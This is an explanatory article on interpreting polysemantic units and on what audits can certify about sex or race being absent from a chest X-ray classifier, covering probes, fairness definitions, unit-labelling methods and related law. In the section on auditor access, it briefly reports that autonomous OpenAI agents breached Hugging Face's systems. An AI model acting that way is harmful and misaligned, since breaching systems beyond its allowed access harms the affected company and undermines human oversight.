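# Interpreting units that respond to several concepts, and what an audit can certify about the absence of a protected attribute from a classifier

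## Units, concepts and the task of the auditor

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a row of figures about a person, to a category. Developers supply labelled examples rather than writing rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels well enough. Training doesn't explain how the classifier reaches its outputs. This matters most when a classifier informs decisions about people, because law and policy restrict decisions that rest on a protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic such as sex, race or age. Developers sometimes respond by stating that their classifier contains no trace of the attribute. An auditor, meaning anyone who examines a system to check claims about it, then has to establish that the attribute is absent from a very large set of numbers.

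An auditor cannot reliably tell whether a network encodes sex or race by examining what each unit responds to. A single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so a label that fits it may still be incomplete. Information about an attribute can also be spread across hundreds of units, none of which anyone would name after it.

### From an image to a decision

A classifier computes in layers. The input to an image classifier is a grid of brightness values, and each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers. The element that does this is a unit: one neuron or, in most image networks, one channel, which repeats the same small calculation at every position in the image and so produces a map of numbers instead of a single one. The value a unit takes for a given input is its activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe the usual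 calculation as a weighted sum followed by a cut-off at zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are activations in the previous layer, the w's are weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. An active earlier unit raises the later unit's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. In the image network that Olah and colleagues studied, units in early layers respond to edges and curves, and units in later layers combine these to detect wheels, floppy ears or dog heads.

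The activations of a whole layer form a vector, a list with one entry per unit. The last vector before the output deserves the most attention in an audit because the network computes its decision from it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) uses DenseNet-121, a standard image network whose last vector has 1,024 entries. For each of 14 chest conditions, a final layer multiplies every entry by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. A threshold then turns that number into a yes or a no.

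### What a unit encodes

In an audit, a concept is a property of inputs that people can name and label, such as "car", "striped" or "patient is female". Interpretability researchers often use the word more broadly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows for concepts that a network uses but that people have no words for. An auditor can mostly set these aside, because the law names the attributes it protects.

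Barez and colleagues describe a neuron in a language model whose activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. When a researcher changes the activation by hand, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue-related matters. The activation therefore both predicts the concept and affects what the model does. In audits, one of these conditions often holds without the other, so it is useful to have separate words for them. Here, a unit "encodes" a concept if its activation helps to tell inputs with the concept from inputs without it, whether or not changing the activation affects the output.

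Many units, unlike the "blue" neuron, respond strongly to two or more concepts that seem unrelated. Olah and colleagues call these units polysemantic. In the image network InceptionV1, for example, unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether the unit detects a single property that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image step by step to raise a unit's activation. The resulting images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no blend of them. AISafety.info, an educational site, explains that a unit detecting a hypothetical shared property such as "sleekness" should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but that experiments on units of this kind found responses only to cats and cars. This is good evidence against a shared property, though it can exclude only the properties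 that somebody thought to test.

An auditor who labels a unit by the images that activate it most strongly can miss other concepts it responds to. If the X-rays that most strongly activate a unit all show enlarged hearts, "enlarged heart" is a fair label, but the unit may also respond, on other images, to something that differs between women and men. Connections between such units are even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts.

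Some units are polysemantic, such as 4e:55, which responds to both cats and cars. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in activation space, so that each unit helps represent several concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic units arose even though the network had enough units for every concept. Researchers still dispute how much polysemanticity superposition explains, but the observation that units respond to several concepts doesn't depend on the explanation.

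### Who audits, and what the developer claims

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists as auditors a company's own teams, trusted third parties, regulators, outside researchers and civil society groups, and ordinary users who report problems. Developers invite some audits, and the law requires others, as in New York City for automated hiring tools. Others are uninvited, such as ProPublica's examination of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that the scores were equally well calibrated across groups, which is another accepted notion of fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues take this to show that analyses of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has fixed the criterion beforehand.

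Claims about a protected attribute can cause the same confusion. A developer may mean that the attribute is not among the inputs, that the network's activations hold no trace of it, or that decisions do not depend on it. The first can be true when the second is false. Pal, Chellappa and Umair (2025), in *Encoding of Demographic and Anatomical Information*, trained networks to detect severe thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber from chest X-rays, "without relying on anatomical measurements or demographic inputs". The phrase accurately describes the inputs, but the same team estimated that the layers carried more information about age and sex than about any of three heart measurements, with high values in the deeper layers. Pal and colleagues did not regard this as a failure, since doctors diagnose the condition by criteria that depend on age and sex. But a hospital would have been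 wrong to take the phrase to mean that the network held no information about sex.

### A chest X-ray classifier as the example

Suppose a hospital uses a chest X-ray classifier like the DenseNet above, which has 1,024 units in its last layer and detects 14 conditions. The developer says the classifier does not contain the patient's sex or race, and the hospital asks an auditor whether this is true.

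If a table of patient records has a column for sex, the developer can delete it and the auditor can confirm that it is gone, though other columns may still stand in for it. An X-ray has no such column, but it still contains information about the patient's sex. An auditor can quantify how much with the AUC, the standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. The AUC is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two women get scores of 0.9 and 0.4 for "female" and two men get 0.6 and 0.1, the score orders three of the four woman–man pairs correctly, and the AUC is 0.75.

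Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists widely believe that they cannot see race in such images. The team looked for a simple explanation but did not find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65 at best. Networks still beat chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and in most cases they did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. An earlier study of 1,296 X-rays from one institution had reached only 0.66, which Gichoya and colleagues tentatively attributed to how that study trained its model. Even so, the weight of the evidence is that a developer cannot remove the information about race by deleting a column of data or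 cropping the image. The hospital's doctors cannot act as a safeguard either, because a radiologist looking at the same images would have no way to notice if the classifier went wrong for Black patients in particular.

### What the auditor gets to see

How far an auditor can investigate depends on the access they have. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the four kinds of access in the table below. The column on who usually has each kind follows Vadlamani and colleagues, except in the last row, where practice varies too much for a general entry.

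| Access | What the auditor gets | Who usually has it | What it allows in the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries of the auditor's choice | Outside researchers, civil society, users | Comparing decisions between groups, or before and after a change to the image |
| Grey-box | Answers plus some internal values, such as raw scores or some activations | Third-party auditors, some regulators | Testing whether the released values predict sex or race |
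| White-box | Weights, all activations, and the ability to retrain | Internal teams, some regulators | Naming units, altering activations, removing an attribute and watching the decisions |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Varies | Checking what the developer trained on and what the developer already found |

Companies resist deeper access because they fear exposing trade secrets and personal data. As a compromise, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the system but cannot copy its weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also lists privacy-preserving access to weights as something a company might grant. In practice the terms can be much narrower. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only external investigation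 conducted after autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days on it in OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public.

How much extra access helps an audit depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with increasing access, starting with the bare prediction, then adding the raw score, and then hidden layers from the output inwards. Extra queries and a larger analysis model improved estimates of the gap between two groups' average predictions more than extra layers did. Access to layers was decisive, however, for catching a developer who passed off the response to one input as the response to another. The classifiers in both tasks were small, and those in the first took only five input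 values, so the relative benefits may not carry over to an X-ray network, though the general pattern makes sense. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs, and such access can do much to answer questions about decisions. But the claim that a network contains no trace of race is about activations, so the network's outputs alone cannot settle it.

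### Encoded and used

The basic tool for reading activations is the probe, a small classifier that an auditor trains to predict an attribute from them. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study by Gichoya and colleagues, gives an example. The team trained a DenseNet-121 only to detect disease on chest X-rays. They then removed its final layer, froze the remaining weights, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the activations just beneath it. On patients who were not in its training data, the new layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86. A DenseNet-121 that the team trained on race from the start reached 0.95.

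An attribute is encoded when some probe can predict it from the activations better than chance, as race was in that disease detector. An attribute is used when changing it, or removing its trace from the activations, changes the classifier's decisions. If erasing the trace of race changed some patients' results from "no disease" to "disease", the detector would be using race. Suppose one unit tracks fluid around the lungs, another tracks sex, and the prediction layer computes its score as 3 × fluid + 0 × sex. A probe can predict sex perfectly from the second unit, but no decision depends on it. If the 0 is changed to 0.5, sex is both encoded and used, but the probe's AUC stays the same.

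Glocker and colleagues showed that a successful probe gives little evidence that a network uses the information the probe finds. They ran the same kind of test on several networks, using CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group from the rest.

| Network under the probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
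| Trained on everyday photographs only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe did as well on the network in the middle row as on the disease detector, although that network had never processed a medical image and so cannot have learned to pick out race from X-rays. For sex, the disease detector and the photograph network both gave AUCs above 0.90. Much of what a probe finds is information that was already in the image and that the layers preserve. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) likewise argues that a chest X-ray model's ability to learn a patient's race does not imply that the model uses it.

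A probe can miss an attribute because the probe is too simple. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) found that a more flexible probe could still recover age after an erasure that prevented simple linear probes from doing so. Glocker and colleagues therefore overstate the probe's sensitivity when they compare it to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity.

Read strictly, then, the developer's statement is almost certainly false. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) examined three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of activations for others to build on, and found that simple linear probes could read demographic information from their activations on chest X-rays. Sharma reports that sex can be predicted from chest X-ray activations with an AUC of 0.99. It is less certain whether the hospital's classifier uses either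 attribute, but results from other networks give some reason to suspect that it does. When Sharma erased sex and age together from the activations of three chest X-ray encoders and retrained a simple disease classifier on what remained, the AUC for two conditions fell by 0.013 to 0.026.

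## Deciding what "absent" is to mean

The developer of the chest X-ray classifier could mean at least seven different things by saying that it contains no trace of the patient's sex. The auditor and the hospital therefore need to agree on one meaning before anyone runs a test.

Z is the protected attribute, here 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. H is the vector of activations in a chosen layer, and W is the true label (whether the patient has the disease). The classifier computes its decision Y from its input with a function f. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", so H ⊥ Z means that knowing the activations doesn't change the probability that the patient is a woman. A vertical bar means "given", so H ⊥ Z ∣ W means that H and Z are independent among patients with the same true label. E stands for an average.

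| Name | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Z is not part of the input | Nobody feeds the patient's sex to the classifier |
| No labelled unit | No unit in H has the label "Z" | Nobody who examined the units named one after sex |
| Linear guardedness | E[H ∣ Z = 1] = E[H ∣ Z = 0] | Each unit has the same average for women and men, and no linear predictor beats a constant guess at sex |
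| Independence | H ⊥ Z | No predictor of any kind can do better than chance |
| Independence given the label | H ⊥ Z ∣ W | Among patients with the same true diagnosis, the activations reveal nothing about sex |
| Demographic parity | Y ⊥ Z | Women and men get each decision equally often |
| Flip invariance | f(z, u) = f(z′, u) for every u | Changing only sex, and keeping all other inputs u, never changes the decision |

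### Claims about the activations

Independence is a very strong claim. If H ⊥ Z, the two groups have equal average activations, so linear guardedness holds, and no unit can correctly be labelled "sex". Demographic parity also holds if the classifier computes its decision from H alone. None of these properties implies independence.

Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The patient is a woman when their product is positive.

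| h₁ | h₂ | Product | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Woman |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | Woman |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | Man |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | Man |

Both units average 0 among women and 0 among men, so a linear probe finds nothing, but multiplying the two activations reveals the patient's sex without error. Each unit is also positive for half the women and half the men, so an auditor who studied the units one at a time, even on every existing image, would have no reason to name either of them after sex. The lack of a labelled unit is therefore weak evidence that an attribute is absent. Real networks are unlikely to store an attribute this neatly, but Sharma's recovery of age after a linear erasure suggests that the difference between linear guardedness and independence matters in practice.

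Linear guardedness is also weaker than its name suggests, even against linear methods. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) define it to mean that, for any convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include squared error and the logistic loss that most probes minimise, but not a plain count of mistakes. Suppose one unit takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four women, and 0 for each of four men. Both groups average 0, so the unit satisfies the definition, but the rule "guess woman if the value exceeds 0.5" is right for seven of the eight patients. If the classifier's last layer used the same cut-off to detect disease, it would flag three of the four women and none of the men. Equal averages therefore don't guarantee that a simple threshold will fail to pick out women, or that decisions will satisfy demographic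 parity.

Independence can also be too strict a requirement. Suppose a disease affects 30% of men and 10% of women, and the last layer of a perfect classifier encodes only the correct diagnosis. Men then get positive results more often than women, so independence and demographic parity both fail, even though the classifier is working as intended. Independence given the label still holds, because patients with the same diagnosis have identical activations.

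He and colleagues call this kind of inference imputation, and they give the highest AUC that anyone can reach by guessing the attribute from the true label alone:

highest AUC from the label = 1/2 + |β|/2, where β = P(W = 1 ∣ Z = 1) − P(W = 1 ∣ Z = 0)

In the example β is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the ceiling is 0.60. If a probe predicts sex from the activations with an AUC reliably above 0.60, the activations contain information about sex beyond what the diagnosis provides. An AUC of 0.60 or less doesn't rule that out, since the probe may have missed it.

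A unit can be independent of a protected attribute overall but still depend on it once the label is known. Suppose a unit and the patient's sex are each coded 0 or 1 by separate fair coin tosses, and the patient is ill exactly when the two values differ. The unit then carries no information about sex across the whole population, but among ill patients it determines sex exactly. He and colleagues prove that, when the disease is more common in one group, the linear versions of independence and independence given the label can both hold only if the activations lose their linear signal about the disease.

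The choice between them depends on what information the hospital regards as legitimate. Under independence given the label, the activations are supposed to contain the diagnosis, even if it gives some information about the patient's sex. If this independence holds, women and men with the same true diagnosis get each decision equally often, so their false positive rates are equal. ProPublica found that COMPAS lacked this kind of equality.

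### Claims about the decisions

Demographic parity concerns how often each group gets a favourable decision. Goyal and colleagues measure departures from it with the demographic parity gap:

Δ = |E[f(X) ∣ Z = 1] − E[f(X) ∣ Z = 0]|

Here X is the whole input and f(X) is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise. A gap of 0 means both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate.

Flip invariance concerns individuals instead. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines a classifier as individually fair for an input if every other input that differs only in the protected attribute gets the same decision, and as fair for a whole domain if this holds for every input in it. Its example is a small hiring network that takes an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's gender, and 0 to 5 years of experience, which gives 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender.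 With five years of experience, the network accepts both the woman and the man if their score is 5 and rejects both if it is 1, and both results satisfy the definition. With a score of 1 and three years of experience, however, it accepts the woman and rejects the man, and this one pair is enough to show that the network isn't fair for the whole domain.

Flip invariance doesn't imply demographic parity. A lender's classifier might use only the applicant's postcode and approve everyone who lives north of the river. Race is not an input, so omission holds, and changing an applicant's recorded race cannot change the decision. But if 80% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants live north of the river, the demographic parity gap is 0.5. Flip invariance would guarantee parity if the remaining inputs were independent of race, which is rarely true of data about people.

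Demographic parity doesn't imply flip invariance. Suppose the input records the applicant's sex Z and the result C of a fair coin toss, each as 0 or 1, and the classifier approves the application when exactly one of them is 1. It approves half the women and half the men, so it satisfies demographic parity. Yet changing any applicant's recorded sex reverses the decision.

Parity depends on both the classifier and the population, whereas flip invariance over a fixed domain depends only on the classifier. If the coin in the earlier example came up 1 nine times in ten, the same classifier would approve 10% of women and 90% of men. An auditor who reports a parity gap therefore has to state whose data produced it, and a hospital with different patients cannot assume its own gap would be the same.

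The result of an activation test can also depend on which layer is tested. A network can compute the coin rule with two units, max(0, Z − C) and max(0, C − Z), whose sum is 1 exactly when Z and C differ. If the next layer holds only that sum and the coin is fair, that layer's activations are independent of sex, and no probe on them can succeed. One layer earlier, max(0, Z − C) is active only for women. Activations in the last layer can therefore be fully independent of sex even when every decision depends on sex, so a claim about "the activations" is incomplete unless it names the layer.

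Flip invariance is harder to define for an X-ray than for a table of data. An X-ray has no entry for sex that the auditor can change, so the auditor has to decide what an X-ray of the same patient with the other sex would look like, including whether the size of the heart should change.

### What each claim takes to check

The claims call for different kinds of access and data, and they protect different interests.

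| Claim | Access | Data | Who would care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Code and documentation | The list of inputs | Anyone bound by a rule against considering the attribute |
| No labelled unit | White-box | Images and concept labels for naming units | Researchers explaining the network; it protects nobody by itself |
| Linear guardedness | Activations of the chosen layer (grey-box or white-box) | Z for each person | People worried about privacy, if recipients will fit only simple models |
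| Independence | Activations of the chosen layer | Z for many people, and probes of several kinds | People worried about privacy in general |
| Independence given the label | Activations of the chosen layer | Both Z and W for each person | People worried about disclosure beyond the diagnosis, or about unequal error rates |
| Demographic parity | Black-box | Decisions and Z for a representative sample | People who want equal outcomes |
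| Flip invariance | Black-box to find a violation; usually white-box to prove that none exists | Inputs in which the auditor can change Z alone | People who want equal treatment |

Privacy has its own entry in the table because activations can cause harm even when no decision depends on the attribute. He et al. consider hospitals that share activations instead of X-rays so that others can train a detector for a collapsed lung. The activations may also reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. A participating hospital could train a probe on activations from its own patients, whose records it has, and apply it to activations from other hospitals' patients. An assurance of demographic parity would not protect those patients' privacy.

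Most of the tests also require the auditor to know the attribute for each person. A developer who never recorded race cannot check whether the activations encode it or whether outcomes differ by race. Flip invariance is an exception for tabular data, because an auditor can change an entry in a made-up application without knowing anything about a real applicant.

### What the rules ask for

None of the main relevant rules on automated decisions requires a model's activations to be free of a protected attribute. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes closest to demographic parity. It allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares groups by sex and by race or ethnicity, dividing each group's selection rate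 by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires employers to disclose these ratios but sets no minimum.

The European Union's AI Act is less specific. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. This requirement is closest to a concern with unequal outcomes, though the article names no statistic or permitted gap. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in the Act's third annex from 2 December 2027, and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

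*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also addresses the need for data about the attribute. It added an Article 4a, which lets developers process sensitive data, such as racial or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They also may not let other parties access it, which could make it difficult to give race labels to an outside auditor. The auditor may instead have to send the developer a test to run. These restrictions do not apply to sex and age, which are not on the EU's list of sensitive categories.

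US lending law now comes closest to omission. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Until 2026, the regulation under it also recognised an "effects test", which let people challenge neutral policies with unequal effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, has dropped that test. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a credit scoring system may use age, provided it doesn't count against elderly applicants, but none of the other protected characteristics. Neutral criteria are unlawful only if a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending to favour or harm a group. The law firm Husch Blackwell gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

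Under this rule, the postcode lender would be liable only if it chose postcodes in order to sort applicants by race, and no test of activations or decisions can establish that intent by itself. The CFPB argued that liability for unequal effects may lead lenders to consider race or sex when they design their policies. Opponents replied that the effects test is an important way to find discrimination as lenders adopt complex AI. Both sides have a point, since a lender can omit race and still produce a large racial gap, and a lender that wants to close the gap will usually need to know applicants' race to measure it.

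The effects test survives for home loans, because the Supreme Court has held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers them, allows claims based on unequal effects. An auditor of a mortgage classifier should therefore still measure outcomes by group. On 29 October 2026, two organisations sued to overturn the CFPB's change, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from one of the groups representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as the second against the rule.

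## Naming what a unit responds to

The claim that no unit in a classifier is labelled "sex" depends on the labelling method. An auditor usually starts with the inputs that activate a unit most. The auditor can then generate artificial inputs that activate it even more, score the unit against a list of labelled concepts, and have a vision-language or language model describe what the unit responds to.

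### The strongest examples

The simplest procedure is to run a collection of inputs through the network, sort them by the unit's activation, and look for what the top ten or twenty have in common. This takes little work and the examples are real, but the pattern may depend on the collection as much as on the unit.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with an early language model. In text from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 were questions about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events, and in novels they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across four text collections, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

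Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for units, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions in activation space, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of units. A clear pattern in a unit's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit specialises in the concept they share.

### Synthetic examples

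Instead of searching a collection, an auditor can search all possible inputs for the one that activates the unit most. This is activation maximisation, the basic form of feature visualisation. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the standard formulation, where a(x) is the unit's activation for input x:

x* = argmax a(x), approached by repeating x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

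The derivative shows how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and η sets the size of the step. The search usually starts from random noise and may stop at a local maximum.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue that building an image from noise to activate a unit helps to separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If the X-rays that most activate a unit all show both an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, the built image may contain only the one the unit responds to. Without constraints, the method produces noisy patterns that activate the unit but show nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore penalise fine detail, shift the image slightly at each step, or use a generative model to keep the image realistic. A generative model gives the most natural results, but it can be hard to tell which details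 come from it and which from the network under audit.

A single synthetic image can also mislead when a unit responds to several things. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a "grocery store" unit that responds to rows of produce and to storefronts, and reports that earlier methods blended the two into one image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once, using an objective that rewarded differences between them. For unit 4e:55, the cat-and-car unit, this produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Rewarding differences can also add details unrelated to the unit.

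In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) found that participants who saw synthetic images predicted a unit's response with 82% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Participants did better with natural images. Synthetic images are probably even less helpful for chest X-rays. If radiologists can't see race in a real X-ray, they are unlikely to recognise it in a synthetic one, even if the unit responds to race.

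### Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human viewer with a calculation. They assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for about 1,200 concepts, most of which people had outlined pixel by pixel. The procedure for one unit is:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
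3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold. Call this set M.
4. For each concept, take the set L of pixels with that label and compute the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

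Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, and that the labels "cat", "car" and "female face" never overlap.

| Name | Pixels with the label | Active pixels among them | Pixels in either set | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 800 | 400 | 1,400 | 0.286 |
| Car | 700 | 350 | 1,350 | 0.259 |
| Female face | 600 | 50 | 1,550 | 0.032 |
| Cat OR car | 1,500 | 750 | 1,750 | 0.429 |
| Cat OR car OR female face | 2,100 | 800 | 2,300 | 0.348 |

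Network Dissection labels this unit "cat". Bau and colleagues noted that a unit may detect several concepts, but they reported only the top one. For this unit, their report would omit a response to cars that is almost as strong. The response to women's faces is below the 0.04 cut-off, so it would be missing even from a report of every concept that passed.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed names that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many combinations to try them all, so they used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one concept, and repeats. In a network that classifies scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. One unit that Network Dissection labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas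 also inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

In the worked example, this search would find "cat OR car", but it would not add "female face", because that lowers the score from 0.429 to 0.348. If a new concept doesn't overlap with the existing formula, adding it raises the IoU only when

a / (m − a) > current IoU

where m is the number of pixels with the new label and a is the number of those on which the unit is active. For "car" the left side is 350/350 = 1, well above the 0.286 for "cat". For "female face" it is 50/550 = 0.091, well below 0.429. Longer formulas therefore reveal other strong responses but tend to leave out weak ones. A weak response can still matter. If the unit is sometimes active on women's faces and never on men's, it carries information about sex.

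Beam search can also miss the formula with the highest IoU. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds it, but that formula would still omit the face here.

IoU is a poor measure for the hospital's auditor because a patient's sex has no outline on an X-ray. The auditor could label every pixel of every woman's X-ray "female", but the unit is active on only 0.5% of pixels by construction. If half the patients are women, the label covers 50% of pixels, and the IoU cannot exceed 0.5/50 = 0.01 even if the unit is active only on women's X-rays. Network Dissection's cut-off is 0.04, so it could never report sex in this case. The same is true of any concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels.

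*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, which needs only one label per image. INVERT averages the unit's activation map into a single number for each image, then computes the AUC to measure how well that number detects a concept. The AUC is the share of pairs, one image with the concept and one without, in which the image with the concept gets the higher number. INVERT searches for the concept, or logical combination of concepts, with the highest AUC. A Mann–Whitney test then estimates how likely an AUC at least this far from 0.5 would be if the unit were unrelated to the concept. The user can also require a name to cover a minimum share of the images, which gives broader names with somewhat lower AUCs.

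Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on output units, whose correct names are known because each stands for one class. On a DenseNet-161 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, INVERT named 86.9% of the units correctly and Network Dissection named 19.1%. The comparison put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because it used rectangles around objects instead of precise outlines. INVERT is still the better fit for the hospital, because patient records can supply one label per X-ray.

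An auditor who uses INVERT has to choose the comparison group carefully. Suppose a test set has 20 images each of cats, cars, women's faces, men's faces and landscapes, and a unit's activation is 9 for every cat, 8 for every car, 3 for every woman's face, and 1 for every man's face and landscape. The AUC for "cat" is 1. The AUC for "woman's face" is only 0.5, because women's faces rank above the 40 men's faces and landscapes but below the 40 cats and cars. Yet an AUC computed on faces alone would be 1, because the unit separates women's faces from men's perfectly. An auditor interested in sex should therefore compare women with men directly, using images that are otherwise similar.

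A long concept list also produces more false positives in the significance test. Bykov and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet classes and 473 broader categories. If a unit were unrelated to all of them, about 74 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance. An auditor who searches many units and concepts for information about sex has to correct for the number of tests, or some of the units that appear to respond to sex will be chance matches.

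### Descriptions written by models

Labelled images are expensive, so researchers began to use models that already connect pictures with words. The best known is CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors and give an image and its caption similar ones. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used it to name units in three steps:

1. For each test image i and each candidate word j, compute the match P_ij = I_i · T_j, where I_i and T_j are CLIP's vectors for the image and the word.
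2. Record the unit's average activation on each image, which gives a list of numbers q.
3. Name the unit after the word whose column of matches in P is most similar to q.

Ordinary cosine similarity worked poorly in the third step, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The measure that worked best gives higher scores to words that fit the strongly activating images and lower scores to words that are likely for any image. With 20,000 common English words as candidates, the method named every unit in five layers of a standard network in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng found the names a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

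MILAN, which Hernandez and colleagues (2022) presented in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, generates a phrase to describe each unit instead of choosing a word. The team trained a captioning model on 60,000 human descriptions of image regions that strongly activate units. They then used MILAN for an audit much like the hospital's, examining 12 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on a version of ImageNet with faces blurred for privacy. They searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "eyes" and inspected the matching units by hand. They found 142 units that responded to human faces, a third fewer than the 213 in similar networks trained on the unblurred images. Several of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces, which suggests that the networks still distinguished between groups of people.

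Researchers now use CLIP-Dissect and INVERT mainly as baselines, and newer methods propose a name and then test it on generated images. In Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues' *LINE* (2026), a language model suggests a new name based on earlier names and the activations they produced. An image generator then makes five pictures of the suggestion, and the unit's average activation on them is the name's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the best names. One unit was first named "pool table" but activated more strongly for "weightlifting", which led to the broader name "physical exercise". On average, 25% of the concepts LINE found were ones that predefined vocabularies had missed.

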